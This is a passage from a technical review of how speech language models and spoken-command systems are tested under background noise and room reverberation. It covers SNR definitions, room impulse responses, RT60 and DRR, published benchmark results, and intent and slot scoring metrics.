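In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 speech LLMs on six tasks, with one to four sounds layered over the same speech. Each mix used sounds from one of four scenes, called Pasture, Extreme Weather, Classroom and Outdoors. The authors label the conditions by the number of sounds instead of the SNR.

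The recipe loops or cuts each sound to the length of the speech. It then defines a scaling factor, the RMS of the speech divided by the RMS of the sound, which gives each sound the same power as the speech. If the sounds are independent, their powers add, and the SNR for K sounds is −10 × log₁₀(K). By this calculation, one, two, three and four sounds give SNRs of 0, −3, −4.8 and −6 dB.

However, the paper's next sentence fixes the scaling factor at 1. This factor may be an extra volume control applied after the sounds have been matched to the speech, in which case the calculated values hold. Taken literally, the sentence means that each sound keeps its recorded level, so the SNR could be almost anything. Anyone can check which reading is right using the public code and recordings, because subtracting a clean recording from its noisy version leaves only the noise, except where the mixture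 was clipped.

The table shows Qwen3-Omni's scores in the Outdoors scene. All are percentages, and higher is better except for word errors.

| | Clean | 1 sound | 2 sounds | 3 sounds | 4 sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR if each sound matches the speech | – | 0 dB | −3 dB | −4.8 dB | −6 dB |
| Word error rate | 1.7 | 5.7 | 48.4 | 259.6 | 557.2 |
| Spoken arithmetic | 91 | 63 | 40 | 18 | 5 |
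| Following spoken instructions | 82.6 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 41.4 | 17.8 |
| Questions about spoken passages | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Speaker's gender | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.9 |
| Speaker's emotion | 47.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 34.1 |

A word error rate above 100% means that a model wrote more wrong words than the speaker said. In one case, a model scored 229% because it explained the line "why fades the lotus of the water" as a metaphor instead of transcribing it. Very high rates therefore partly measure how much a model writes when it fails to transcribe, so a rise from 260% to 557% doesn't mean that it recognized half as many words.

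Zhang and colleagues conclude that noise harms reasoning more than perception. The scores support this only in part. Answering questions about a passage, which they class as reasoning, held up well, while emotion recognition, which they class as perception, fell by 13 points with a single sound. Arithmetic also suffers because one misheard digit makes the answer wrong even if the model reasons perfectly, much as one misheard word can spoil a slot that depends on it. Giving a text model the transcripts of the noisy audio would help separate mishearing from bad reasoning.

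Some scores may hardly depend on how well a model recognizes speech. With four outdoor sounds added, another model, SALMONN, had a word error rate of 509% and answered no arithmetic questions correctly. Yet its score for following spoken instructions fell only from 58.4 on clean speech to 54.6. A language model graded those answers and may have given credit for plausible text that had little to do with the request.

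The next table compares the scenes with three sounds. The word error rate is the median across the 11 models, and the other two columns are averages. All three were calculated from the published scores.

| Scene and sounds | Word error rate | Spoken arithmetic | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 3.9 | 66.7 | 65.5 |
| Classroom: clock, coughing, typing, drinking | 18.4 | 40.1 | 56.2 |
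| Pasture: cows, dogs, hens, sheep | 36.6 | 21.7 | 47.6 |
| Extreme Weather: rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes | 46.5 | 12.6 | 41.5 |
| Outdoors: children, birds, stream, footsteps | 61.6 | 6.4 | 30.7 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the Outdoors result to sounds that resemble speech. Their example is background laughter in the January version of the paper and children playing in the version published in July (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). But the Outdoors mixtures also contain streams, birds and footsteps, and the published scores don't separate the effect of children playing from that of the other sounds. For the Classroom, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models can pick up parts of the speech in the gaps between keystrokes or clock ticks.

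Both explanations depend on the unresolved scaling factor. If every sound had the same power as the speech, the differences between scenes would come from the character of the sounds. If the sounds kept their recorded levels, the Classroom might be easiest simply because its clocks and keyboards were quiet.

The appendix also misreports word error rates above 100%. According to its caption, values below 1 were multiplied by 100 to turn them into percentages, but a rate above 100% is a fraction above 1, so it was left unconverted. SALMONN's rate with three weather sounds is 170.19% in the main results but appears in the appendix as 1.70, which someone reading only the appendix would take for a nearly perfect score.

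### What a paper has to state

An SNR is reproducible only if the paper states whether power was measured over the whole clip, only during speech, or only where speech and noise overlap. For the slammed door, that choice changes the noise level by 10 dB. When several sounds play at once, the paper must also state whether the SNR applies to each sound or to their sum.

To reproduce the noisy speech, another laboratory needs the names of the noise files, where each excerpt starts, where it is placed in the command, the sampling rate during mixing, how out-of-range samples were handled, and the random seed. *SQuTR* gives its formula, trimming rule and protection against clipping, but its description of the mixing doesn't specify which seconds of each five-minute DEMAND recording it used. *Audio2Tool* names the noise collection and the three levels but doesn't define the SNR or give a seed. Publishing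 the clean speech and the scaled noise as separate files would fill most of these gaps, because anyone could add them together and measure the SNR however they prefer.

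## Adding room reverberation

Unlike background noise, reverberation comes from the speaker's own voice, which reaches the microphone directly and then again after bouncing off the walls, ceiling and furniture. The reflections are usually quieter than the direct sound, and together they blur one word into the next. To test a system with reverberation, researchers add the reflections of a chosen room to existing recordings.

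### Copying, delaying and adding

The recipe needs a room impulse response (RIR), a recording or simulation of how the room answers one short click. Each number in a digital RIR gives the strength of the sound that arrives after a certain delay. A program makes one copy of the speech for each number, scales it, delays it, and adds all the copies together. This operation is convolution:

y[n] = Σₖ h[k] × x[n − k]

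Here x is the original recording, h is the RIR, y is the reverberant recording, n is the sample index, and k is the delay in samples.

Suppose a recording has two samples, 8 and 4, and the RIR has three values, or taps: 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sound (× 1) | 8 | 4 | | |
| First reflection (× 0.5) | | 4 | 2 | |
| Second reflection (× 0.25) | | | 2 | 1 |
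| Reverberant recording | 8 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

The sound now lasts four samples instead of two. The second sample used to be half the size of the first but now equals it, because a reflection of the 8 is added to the 4. In the same way, reflections of a loud vowel can cover the soft consonant after it.

Real RIRs are much longer. *Efficient Implementation of the Room Simulator* (Kim, Variani and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's room simulator, in which the average RIR had 3,893 values and lasted about a quarter of a second. Applying one directly to a seven-second recording would take about 455 million multiplications, so programs use the fast Fourier transform, which gives the same result with far less computation.

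Late reflections degrade speech recognition more than early ones do. Recognisers usually analyse speech in windows of a few hundredths of a second. *A Study of Enhancement, Augmentation, and Autoencoder Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2018) explains that researchers consider early reflections easy to handle because they roughly rescale the spectrum by a constant amount. Late reflections extend into later windows, where they overlap with other sounds.

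### Reverberation time and the direct-to-reverberant ratio

The reverberation time (RT60) is how long sound takes to fall by 60 dB, to a millionth of its power, after the source stops. With an RT60 of 0.6 seconds, the level drops by 10 dB every tenth of a second. Background noise usually hides the end of the decay, so acousticians measure part of it and extrapolate. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) fits a line to the decay between 5 and 35 dB below the starting level.

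RT60 describes how quickly the reflections fade but not how strong they are compared with the direct sound. That is the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR):

DRR = 10 × log₁₀(energy of the direct sound ÷ energy of the reflections)

In the three-tap example, the direct sound has an energy of 1 and the reflections have 0.5² + 0.25², or 0.3125, so the DRR is about 5 dB.

Moving away from the microphone lowers the DRR but hardly changes the RT60. Each doubling of the distance weakens the direct sound by 6 dB, while the reflections stay about equally strong throughout the room. Speech from four metres away therefore has a DRR about 18 dB lower than speech from half a metre away.

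Two rooms with the same RT60 can also have different DRRs at the same distance. In *Treble10*, Mullins, Götz and colleagues (2025) simulated a meeting room of 14 cubic metres and a living room of 41 cubic metres, with reverberation times of 0.38 and 0.37 seconds. A common approximation for the distance in metres at which direct sound and reflections are equally strong is 0.057 × √(volume ÷ RT60). This gives a DRR of about −13 dB in the meeting room and −8 dB in the living room for someone 1.5 metres from the microphone. The meeting room would probably be harder for a recogniser, because its reflections are concentrated in a smaller space.

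DRR values from different papers are not always comparable. Goswami counts only sound within a window of 2.5 milliseconds around the first arrival as direct, while some researchers include reflections up to 50 milliseconds later because these help people understand speech. A strong reflection from a tabletop 5 milliseconds after the direct sound lowers the ratio under Goswami's definition and raises it under the broader one.

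### Measured and simulated rooms

To measure an RIR, researchers play a known signal, often a tone that sweeps from low to high, through a loudspeaker and compute the RIR from what a microphone records. This captures the real room, including its furniture, but takes a lot of time. For *Building and Evaluation of a Real Room Impulse Response Dataset* (2018), Szöke, Skácel and colleagues placed 31 microphones in each of eight rooms, with some microphones in places such as drawers and a waste bin.

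Simulation is much faster. The usual technique, the image method, treats the walls as mirrors and replaces each reflection with a virtual speaker behind a wall. In the version Kim and colleagues give, a virtual speaker d metres away adds a copy of the sound with strength rᵍ ÷ d, where r is the share of the sound's amplitude that a wall reflects and g is the number of bounces. The copy arrives after d ÷ 343 seconds, since sound travels at 343 metres per second. For example, if r is 0.8, a direct path of 2 metres gives a strength of 0.5, and a 5-metre path with one bounce gives 0.16. The reflection arrives about 9 milliseconds after the direct sound.

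This method normally assumes an empty, box-shaped room. Ko, Peddinti and colleagues, in *A Study on Data Augmentation of Reverberant Speech for Robust Speech Recognition*, simulated a real room from its documented properties and found that the result lacked the rich late reverberation of the measured RIR. Mullins and colleagues report that simple simulators often leave out how sound bends around furniture and scatters off rough surfaces. Their simulation models both effects, though several of them work for the company that sells the software.

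Szöke and colleagues tested how much these differences matter. They played speech through a loudspeaker in two rooms, recorded it, and compared a Czech recogniser's word accuracy on these recordings with its accuracy on artificial versions. The table shows how many percentage points higher the accuracy was on the artificial versions than on the recordings. A negative number means it was lower.

| Microphone position | Measured RIR | Simulated RIR | Measured RIR plus room noise | Simulated RIR plus room noise |
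|---|---|---|---|---|
| In view, facing the loudspeaker | 4.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.3 |
| Hidden in a shelf | 13.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 13.0 |
| Hidden in a drawer | 11.9 | 21.5 | 2.2 | 14.8 |

A measured RIR reproduced the real result closely once the researchers added noise recorded by the same microphone in the same room. Simulated RIRs also came close on average for microphones in view, but the error varied widely between microphones. For hidden microphones, the simulated RIRs made the test much too easy. A simulated test may therefore suit a smart speaker on an open table better than a phone under a cushion.

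### Preparing the recordings

An RIR often begins with a short silence while the sound travels to the microphone. For a speaker 2 metres away, this lasts about 6 milliseconds, which makes no difference to an intent score. But some RIR files start with a longer silence, and convolution then delays the whole command. A door slam timed to cover the word "seven" would miss part of it. Removing the silence before the direct sound restores the alignment.

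The reverberant recording is also longer than the original. A two-second command and a half-second RIR give a recording of about two and a half seconds. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, cut the result back to the original length. This does little harm if the original recording ends in silence. If it ends right after the last word, the cut removes reflections that a real microphone would pick up, and it may also remove the end of that word if the experimenter hasn't aligned the reverberant recording with the original.

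Shortening the RIR, however, changes the simulated room. Kim and colleagues trained recognisers with shortened RIRs and tested them on speech re-recorded in a room like a living room. Cutting each RIR where it had fallen 20 dB below its peak did not clearly reduce accuracy. Cutting at 5 dB raised the word error rate on one device from 21.7% to 29.5%, so the late reflections had been useful in training. Removing them from a test would make the test easier than the stated RT60 suggests.

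Convolution also changes the loudness. In the three-tap example, the total energy rises from 80 to 145, or 2.6 dB. Lebryk and colleagues scale the reverberant recording to the RMS of the original. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) instead sets the energy of the RIR to a fixed value and then scales the recording by its highest peak, so one loud moment can determine the volume of the whole command.

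Experimenters normally add noise after reverberation. *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017) gives the usual formula, which convolves the speech with the RIR and then adds the noise. If experimenters add fan noise to the original speech and then convolve the mixture, the fan seems to be in the speaker's mouth. A more realistic simulation convolves the fan noise with an RIR for the fan's position in the room, as Ko and colleagues do for noises with a definite location. Noise recorded in a real kitchen already contains that kitchen's reverberation, so it doesn't need to be convolved with an RIR.

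The order also affects the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If the experimenter sets the noise to 10 dB below the original speech in the three-tap example and then adds it to the reverberant version, the actual SNR is 12.6 dB, because the reflections have made the speech stronger. Szöke and colleagues avoid this by scaling the noise to match the SNR of the speech they had recorded in the room.

### Why the SNR is not enough

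Reverberation can cause errors without any added noise. *REMORA* (2026), a paper on a voice-operated memory aid, reports a word error rate of 5.7% on unmodified audiobook recordings, 9.3% with noise at 10 dB, and 10.0% with light reverberation alone (an RT60 of 0.35 seconds). A table that listed only the SNR would not distinguish the reverberant recordings from the clean ones.

The paper concludes that researchers should report such systems' robustness to reverberation instead of their results at a series of SNRs. The experiment gives only weak support for this. It covers one synthetic room, and each condition used a different, non-random part of the test set, so the difference between 9.3% and 10.0% means little. Stronger noise could also have reversed the order of the two results.

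Early reflections can make speech easier to understand, and late ones do more harm when they fade slowly, so treating the reflections as noise and using the DRR as the SNR would not solve the problem either. A reverberant test should therefore be reported with the RT60, the DRR and its definition, and the source of the RIRs. If the test also includes noise, the report should give an SNR that uses the reverberant speech as the signal.

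### Intent accuracy with noise, reverberation and both

The most useful published comparison for intents is in *RobustDistiller* (Guimarães, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023). *RobustDistiller* compares speech encoders on three tasks, including recognising intents in the smart-home dataset Fluent Speech Commands. It tests each encoder on clean speech and on speech with noise, reverberation, or both, using the same disturbances for every encoder.

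The noise came from DCASE2020, which contains 64 hours of recordings from places such as airports, parks and buses. The SNR ranged from −5 to 20 dB. *Improving the Robustness of DistilHuBERT to Unseen Noisy Conditions via Data Augmentation* (2022), an earlier study with the same four conditions, used SNRs no lower than 0 dB, so the noisy scores in the two papers are not directly comparable.

For each reverberant command, Guimarães and colleagues drew a random RIR from OpenSLR's *Simulated Room Impulse Response Database*. Ko and colleagues simulated the database's 60,000 RIRs, 100 for each of 200 small, 200 medium and 200 large rooms. The small rooms have sides of 1 to 10 metres, the medium rooms 10 to 30 metres, and the large rooms 30 to 50 metres. About two-thirds of the reverberant commands would therefore have come from rooms at least 10 metres long and wide, a size that is unusual in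 a smart home.

The table covers encoders that Guimarães and colleagues did not retrain on noisy speech. The last four are compressed models with about a quarter of the parameters. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

| Encoder | Clean | Noise | Reverberation | Both | Both, if the harms multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 92.83 | 69.26 | 68.78 | 50.88 | 51.3 |
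| HuBERT Base | 98.34 | 78.70 | 75.77 | 59.08 | 60.6 |
| WavLM Base+ | 98.84 | 83.13 | 89.35 | 68.20 | 75.1 |
| LightHuBERT | 98.60 | 83.73 | 88.19 | 70.45 | 74.9 |
| Distilwav2vec2 | 86.05 | 39.81 | 29.24 | 17.37 | 13.5 |
| DistilHuBERT | 94.12 | 48.72 | 47.72 | 24.31 | 24.7 |
| DistilWavLM | 94.89 | 63.25 | 48.43 | 31.69 | 32.3 |

Scores on clean speech do not reliably predict performance in a reverberant room. DistilWavLM is only 4 points behind WavLM on clean speech but 41 points behind with reverberation. Similarly, in preliminary tests for *FFASR* (2026), a benchmark for distant speech, several speech recognisers performed almost equally well on speech recorded close to the microphone but differed sharply when the same sentences were placed in simulated rooms.

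Whether noise or reverberation does more harm depends on the encoder. They harm wav2vec 2.0 about equally, while WavLM loses 16 points to noise and 9 to reverberation. WavLM had some preparation for noise, however, so Guimarães and colleagues excluded one noise collection from its tests to avoid data leakage.

The last column shows whether noise and reverberation reduce accuracy independently. Wav2vec 2.0 keeps 74.6% of its clean accuracy under noise and 74.1% under reverberation. If the two effects were independent, the model would keep 74.6% of 74.1% of its clean accuracy under both, for an accuracy of 51.3%. The measured accuracy is 50.9%. Fluent Speech Commands has 3,793 test recordings, so a gap this small could easily be due to chance.

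For WavLM, the same calculation gives 75.1%, but the measured accuracy is 68.2%, clearly worse than the separate results suggest. WavLM may cope with reverberation by using details of the speech that noise then hides, but the experiment did not test this. Distilwav2vec2 does better than predicted, perhaps because it recognizes the same easy commands under either disturbance. An engineer who needs to know how a system performs in a noisy, echoing kitchen therefore has to test it with noise and reverberation together.

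Guimarães and colleagues also compared room sizes, and found lower intent accuracy in medium and large rooms than in small ones. The cause may be longer reverberation or a lower DRR rather than size itself, and the comparison doesn't separate these two effects. Sabine's formula estimates RT60 from a room's volume, surface area and absorption. For square rooms 3 metres high whose surfaces absorb half the sound, it gives about 0.22 seconds with sides of 5 metres, 0.37 with 20 metres and 0.42 with 40 metres. The speaker also tends to be further from the microphone in a larger room, which lowers the DRR. Real rooms of similar size can differ greatly in reverberation time. Two living rooms simulated by Mullins and colleagues have volumes of 41 and 43 cubic metres but reverberation times of 0.37 and 0.87 seconds.

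### Word errors by reverberation time and distance

Goswami's *RIR-Mega-Speech* labels every recording with its RT60 and DRR. It combines about 5,200 audiobook recordings with about 5,000 simulated RIRs to make 117.5 hours of reverberant speech. Goswami tested the small version of the Whisper recogniser on part of this collection. The intervals in the table come from randomly resampling the recordings 2,000 times and recalculating the error rate each time.

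| Condition | Recordings | Word error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,500 | 5.20% | 4.69–5.78% |
| Reverberant | 1,500 | 7.70% | 7.04–8.35% |
| Reverberant, equal loudness | 500 | 8.00% | 6.57–9.58% |
| Reverberant, equal loudness, white noise at 10–15 dB | 500 | 30.95% | 27.22–34.87% |

Because the first two rows use the same sentences, Goswami could also compare them sentence by sentence. Reverberation raised the word error rate by 2.50 percentage points, with an interval of 2.06 to 2.98 points.

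The error rate varied widely around the average. It was about 6% at an RT60 of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds and about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, and the confidence intervals of these two groups do not overlap. The error rate fell as the DRR rose, most steeply below 0 dB, and came close to the clean level above 10 dB. It was highest in rooms with both a long RT60 and a low DRR. Some combinations of RT60 and DRR had fewer than ten recordings in the whole collection, so their averages are unreliable.

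Equalising the loudness made no clear difference, but white noise nearly quadrupled the error rate. Goswami concludes that noise dominates the errors at these levels. The test can't show how noise and reverberation combine, because it didn't include white noise without reverberation. Some of the 23-point increase might occur in any room, while the rest might occur only because the reflections had already weakened the speech cues.

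*Whisper-RIR-Mega*, Goswami's comparison of five Whisper models, needs more care. It describes its RIRs as real, but they come from a collection that *RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2025) describes as simulated. It also reports a word error rate of 35.88% for the small Whisper model on clean speech, but a character error rate of only 2.05%. A hundred English words contain roughly 550 characters including spaces, so a 2.05% error rate means about 11 wrong characters, which could affect at most about 11 words, not 36.

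The published word error rates make sense if they are percentages of recordings with at least one transcription error. All ten correspond to a whole number of the 1,600 test recordings. Under this interpretation, reverberation raised the share of transcripts with errors from 54.9% to 70.4% for the smallest model and from 29.0% to 31.3% for the largest. Larger models would still be more robust, but these figures should not be compared with word error rates from other papers.

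Part of a good score on a well-known test set with added reverberation can come from a model's adaptation to the original benchmark. Lebryk and colleagues looked for mistakes in the official transcript of a public benchmark and checked whether recognisers repeated them. Cohere-Transcribe reproduced 29% of these mistakes on the original recordings and still 26% after the researchers added reverberation from measured RIRs.

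### The gap in intent and slot results

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to report intent or slot scores for speech with added reverberation. The SLURP test by Choi and colleagues used babble. SLURP's own distant recordings contain real reverberation, so comparing scores on them with scores on the headset recordings would give a rough first estimate of its effect. The difference would also reflect room noise and speakers turning away from the microphones.

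Word errors suggest what such a study might find. When Goswami listened to eight of the recordings with the most errors, the mistakes included "bat" transcribed as "bad" and missing words such as "the" and "to". A missing "the" rarely changes a request, but a wrong consonant can put the wrong name in a slot.

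## Scoring intents and slots and calculating the drop

How much a misheard word lowers a system's score depends on the scoring method. Suppose someone says "Wake me at nine thirty on Monday" beside a running dishwasher, and the system transcribes "nine thirty" as "five thirty". The correct output has the intent "set alarm", the time "nine thirty" and the date "Monday". The system gets the intent and date right but the time wrong, so the alarm will ring four hours early.

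### Five scores for one misheard alarm

Intent accuracy ignores the slots, so the misheard alarm counts as fully correct. Researchers who use SLURP have to state whether an intent counts as correct only when both of its parts, the scenario and the action, are right. Bastianelli and colleagues tested two text models on oracle transcripts. The better one got the scenario right for 90.2% of requests, the action for 87.0%, and both for 84.8%.

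Exact match counts a request as correct only if the intent and every slot are right, so the misheard alarm scores zero, which is the right score from the user's point of view. Requests with many slots fail more often under this rule. If a system has a 90% chance of getting each slot right, independently of the others, it gets every slot right in only 66% of requests with four slots. *Back Transcription as a Method for Evaluating Robustness of Natural Language Understanding* (2023) suggests that failing a whole request for one wrong slot may be too restrictive as a measure of robustness.

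Slot F1 gives credit for each slot separately. It uses the number of correct slots (true positives, TP), spurious slots (false positives, FP) and missed slots (false negatives, FN):

F1 = 2 × TP ÷ (2 × TP + FP + FN)

In the strict version, a slot is correct only if both its kind and its value match. "Monday" is a true positive, "five thirty" is a false positive, and the missing "nine thirty" is a false negative. The F1 is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. For a whole test set, the scoring program normally adds up the counts from all requests before calculating F1, so a request with four slots counts four times as much as a request with one.

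SLU-F1, which Bastianelli and colleagues introduced with SLURP, gives partial credit for a misheard value. If the system finds the right kind of slot, the scoring program adds 1 to the true positives and adds the distance between the predicted and correct values to both the false positives and the false negatives. It does this once with words and once with characters. "Five thirty" has one wrong word out of two, a distance of 0.5, and two wrong characters out of 11, a distance of about 0.18. The F1 is 80% with words and 92% with characters. Adding the counts from both gives an SLU-F1 of 85%.

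Slots edit F1, from Lai and colleagues, counts the words inside slots. The program first aligns the system's transcript with the correct one, because a dropped or added word would otherwise shift all the later labels. An added word is a false positive, a missing word is a false negative, and a wrong word is both. "Thirty" and "Monday" are correct and "five" is wrong, so the score is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%.

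| Score | What it counts | Result for the misheard alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Intent accuracy | requests with the right intent | 100% |
| SLU-F1 | slots, with partial credit for similar values | 85% |
| Slots edit F1 | words inside slots | 67% |
| Slot F1 | slots with the right kind and value | 50% |
| Exact match | requests with everything right | 0% |

The partial credit in SLU-F1 doesn't always reflect how much harm an error does. Bastianelli and colleagues justify the character version with "pizzas" for "pizza", which rarely changes an order. If that is the only slot in a request, SLU-F1 is about 63%. "Five thirty" for "nine thirty" is a worse mistake, but it scores about 75% if the time is the only slot. Bastianelli and colleagues also found that character distances up to 0.2 mostly reflect negligible errors, such as "Sara" for "Sarah", but the misheard alarm time falls within that range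 too. SLU-F1 is useful alongside strict F1, because a large gap between them suggests that a system finds the slots but gets their values slightly wrong. On its own, SLU-F1 makes a system look better than its users would find it. One SLURP cascade scored 62.7 under strict F1 and 69.5 under SLU-F1 on the same output.

Slots edit F1 also counts substitutions twice, as Lai, Cao and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in a companion paper, *Towards Semi-Supervised Semantics Understanding from Speech*. If a recogniser writes "taco ma" for the city of Tacoma, that one error counts as two spurious words and one missing word. But scoring only the requests whose transcripts have the correct number of words can be worse. The companion paper lists an earlier system with a slot score of 93.8 calculated this way. That score leaves out requests where the recogniser dropped or added a word, which are probably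 among the hardest.

Industry papers often report error rates instead of accuracy. *Multi-task RNN-T with Semantic Decoder for Streamable Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) uses two. Its semantic error rate counts a wrong intent as one more slot error. Its interpretation error rate counts an utterance as wrong if it has any error in intent or slots, so it equals one minus exact match accuracy.

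### Flight requests in everyday noise

In a 2020 experiment, Lai and colleagues measured these scores for several systems. For each ATIS recording, they drew five noise files from MS-SNSD, one for each level from 0 to 40 dB, and used separate files for training and testing.

The older cascade in the table pairs a recogniser built in the Kaldi toolkit with BERT, a 2018 language model that labels the intent and slots. The newer cascade uses a neural recogniser that Lai and colleagues trained on 960 hours of audiobooks and then on ATIS. The end-to-end model connects such a recogniser to BERT and trains them together. SpeechBERT is a version of BERT that takes audio segments instead of written words. The last three rows show the same designs after training on noisy recordings, and their clean scores come from the companion paper.

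| System | Word errors, clean | Word errors, noisy | Slots edit F1, clean | Slots edit F1, noisy | Intent F1, clean | Intent F1, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older cascade | 13.3% | 44.7% | 85.13 | 69.55 | 94.56 | 88.94 |
| Newer cascade | 1.4% | 9.0% | 93.69 | 90.09 | 97.01 | 95.74 |
| SpeechBERT | 1.4% | 9.0% | 92.36 | 81.72 | 97.40 | 94.05 |
| End-to-end | 2.2% | 9.6% | 95.88 | 91.54 | 97.26 | 96.14 |
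| Newer cascade, noisy training | 1.7% | 3.5% | 93.41 | 92.52 | 96.79 | 96.49 |
| SpeechBERT, noisy training | 1.8% | 3.6% | 92.66 | 88.70 | 96.91 | 96.15 |
| End-to-end, noisy training | 2.1% | 3.6% | 96.38 | 95.46 | 97.65 | 97.40 |

The intent column contains F1 scores, not accuracy. The two are equal if every request has one intent and the program pools the counts, because each wrong intent then counts as one false positive and one false negative.

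Every system lost more on slots than on intents. Intent scores fell less because most ATIS requests are about flights, so a system can often get the intent right by guessing that. On SNIPS, a second set of commands for which Lai and colleagues used synthetic voices, the older cascade's intent score fell from 94.8 to 77.0, about three times its loss on ATIS. The end-to-end model's slot score on SNIPS fell from 83.4 to 74.2, but after noisy training it fell only from 82.1 to 80.0. Noisy training therefore lowered the slot score by about a point on clean speech and raised it by nearly six on noisy speech.

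The measured drop for a noise-trained model depends on which clean score is the baseline, and the main paper gives only noisy scores for these models. The noise-trained end-to-end model scores 95.46 in noise and 96.38 on clean speech, a loss of 0.9 points. Using the clean score of the version without noisy training, 95.88, would shrink the loss to 0.4 points and would make the model's intent score seem to improve in noise.

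An oracle score, measured with the correct transcript, limits only what the same text model can be expected to do with a transcript. Lai and colleagues call BERT's oracle slot score of 95.64 an upper bound, but the end-to-end model beat it on clean audio. That model was trained differently and uses signals from the recogniser as well as words.

### Points, percentages and error ratios

The older cascade's slot score fell by 15.6 points, and the slot score of the end-to-end model without noisy training fell by 4.3, so the end-to-end model is much more robust by that measure. But both models' errors, taken as 100 minus the score, roughly doubled, from 14.9 to 30.5 for the cascade and from 4.1 to 8.5 for the end-to-end model. The next table applies three measures to all the slot scores.

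| System | Points lost | Share of clean score lost | Noisy errors ÷ clean errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older cascade | 15.6 | 18.3% | 2.05 |
| SpeechBERT | 10.6 | 11.5% | 2.39 |
| End-to-end | 4.3 | 4.5% | 2.05 |
| Newer cascade | 3.6 | 3.8% | 1.57 |
| SpeechBERT, noisy training | 4.0 | 4.3% | 1.54 |
| End-to-end, noisy training | 0.9 | 1.0% | 1.25 |
| Newer cascade, noisy training | 0.9 | 1.0% | 1.14 |

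The older cascade is the least robust system by points lost, but SpeechBERT is the least robust by error ratio.

The number of points lost is the right measure for someone who has to deal with the failures. If exact match falls by 15 points, 15 more requests in every hundred fail, whatever the clean score was. This is also the easiest figure to check. It is less suitable for comparing systems with very different clean scores, because a system that starts at 30 can't lose 40 points.

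The share of the clean score lost corrects for that. A fall from 40 to 30 is a loss of 25%, and a fall from 90 to 80 is a loss of 11%. This share measures only how much of the performance in quiet is lost in noise. It is also the right measure for testing whether two disturbances act independently, as with the noise and reverberation figures from Guimarães and colleagues. Papers sometimes report "a 5% drop" without specifying whether it is in points or a share of the clean score. Lai and colleagues report drops of 4–27% for their baselines, which match the table only as shares of the clean score.

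The error ratio is more informative for systems close to 100%. A fall from 99% to 97% is only two percentage points, but it triples the number of failures users meet. However, the ratio is unstable when errors are rare, since going from one error to three in a thousand requests also gives a ratio of three. It also makes poor systems look more robust than they are, because a system that already fails half the time can at most double its errors.

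None of these three measures shows which system is best in noise. Without noisy training, the newer cascade lost less than the end-to-end model on all three, but the end-to-end model still had the higher slot score in noise, 91.5 against 90.1. If a paper reports both clean and noisy scores, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### Summarising a whole curve

Testing at several noise levels gives each system a curve instead of a single drop. The invented systems A and B from the first section illustrate how researchers reduce a curve to one number. System A has a slot F1 score of 76 on clean speech and 71, 55 and 27 at 20, 10 and 0 dB. System B scores 71 on clean speech and 69, 61 and 36 at the same noise levels.

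| Summary of slot F1 | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 0, 10 and 20 dB | 51.0 | 55.3 |
| Average over 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB | 61.0 | 61.6 |
| Area under the curve from 0 to 20 dB, divided by 20 | 52.0 | 56.8 |
| SNR at which the score is half the clean score | 3.9 dB | just below 0 dB |
| SNR at which the score is 60 | 13.1 dB | 9.6 dB |

The plain average is simple but depends on the choice of levels. The second row adds 30 and 40 dB, where both systems are assumed to reach their clean scores. Including these two easy levels cuts B's lead from 4.3 points to 0.6. The noisy ATIS scores pool the same five levels, so they probably understate the differences in loud noise.

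The area under the curve is the area below straight lines joining neighbouring points. Dividing it by the width of the range turns it back into a score. This score is close to the plain average when the levels are evenly spaced, but it is fairer when they are not. For example, if a test uses 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 15 dB, three of the five levels lie in the lowest third of the range, so a plain average gives that third too much weight. Neither summary accounts for how often users encounter each level.

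The halving point is the noise level at which a system's score falls to half its clean value. Half of system A's clean slot score of 76 is 38, which lies between its scores at 0 and 10 dB, and linear interpolation puts the halving point at 3.9 dB. System B's halving point is outside the tested range, so a paper could report it only as "below 0 dB". Because the target depends on each system's own clean score, a system with a poor clean score can have an impressive halving point without ever being usable. A fixed target avoids this problem, as in the "critical SNR" for word errors described earlier. For example, to keep a slot F1 of 60, A needs 3.5 dB less noise than B does.

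A single number can't show whether two systems swap rank as noise increases. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested systems on classifying sentences as positive or negative, with babble in the background. Google's Gemini was 2.0 points ahead of a Whisper-based cascade on clean speech but 5.6 points behind at 0 dB.

### Plotting the score against word errors

Because the same SNR can lead to very different transcripts, *Measuring the Effect of Transcription Noise on Downstream Language Understanding Tasks* (Shapira, Chazan and Cohen, 2025) plots the task score against the word error rate. This shows how well the text model handles a bad transcript, separately from how well the recogniser handles noise. It works only for systems whose answer comes from a transcript, such as cascades.

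A speech synthesiser reads written dialogues aloud in a single voice. A program then adds simulated reverberation with an RT60 between 0.15 and 1 second, followed by office sounds at 10, 5, 0, −5 and −10 dB. The small English Whisper model transcribes every version. Together with the correct text, this gives seven sets of transcripts with word error rates from 0 to about 90%. Four language models then use these transcripts for three tasks.

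Shapira and colleagues define the noise-toleration point as the lowest word error rate at which the score is significantly below the score on correct text. They calculate a margin of error around each average score as 1.96 × σ ÷ √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of scores. The toleration point is where the top of the margin around the noisy score meets the bottom of the margin around the score on correct text. They also use the area under the curve to compare models overall.

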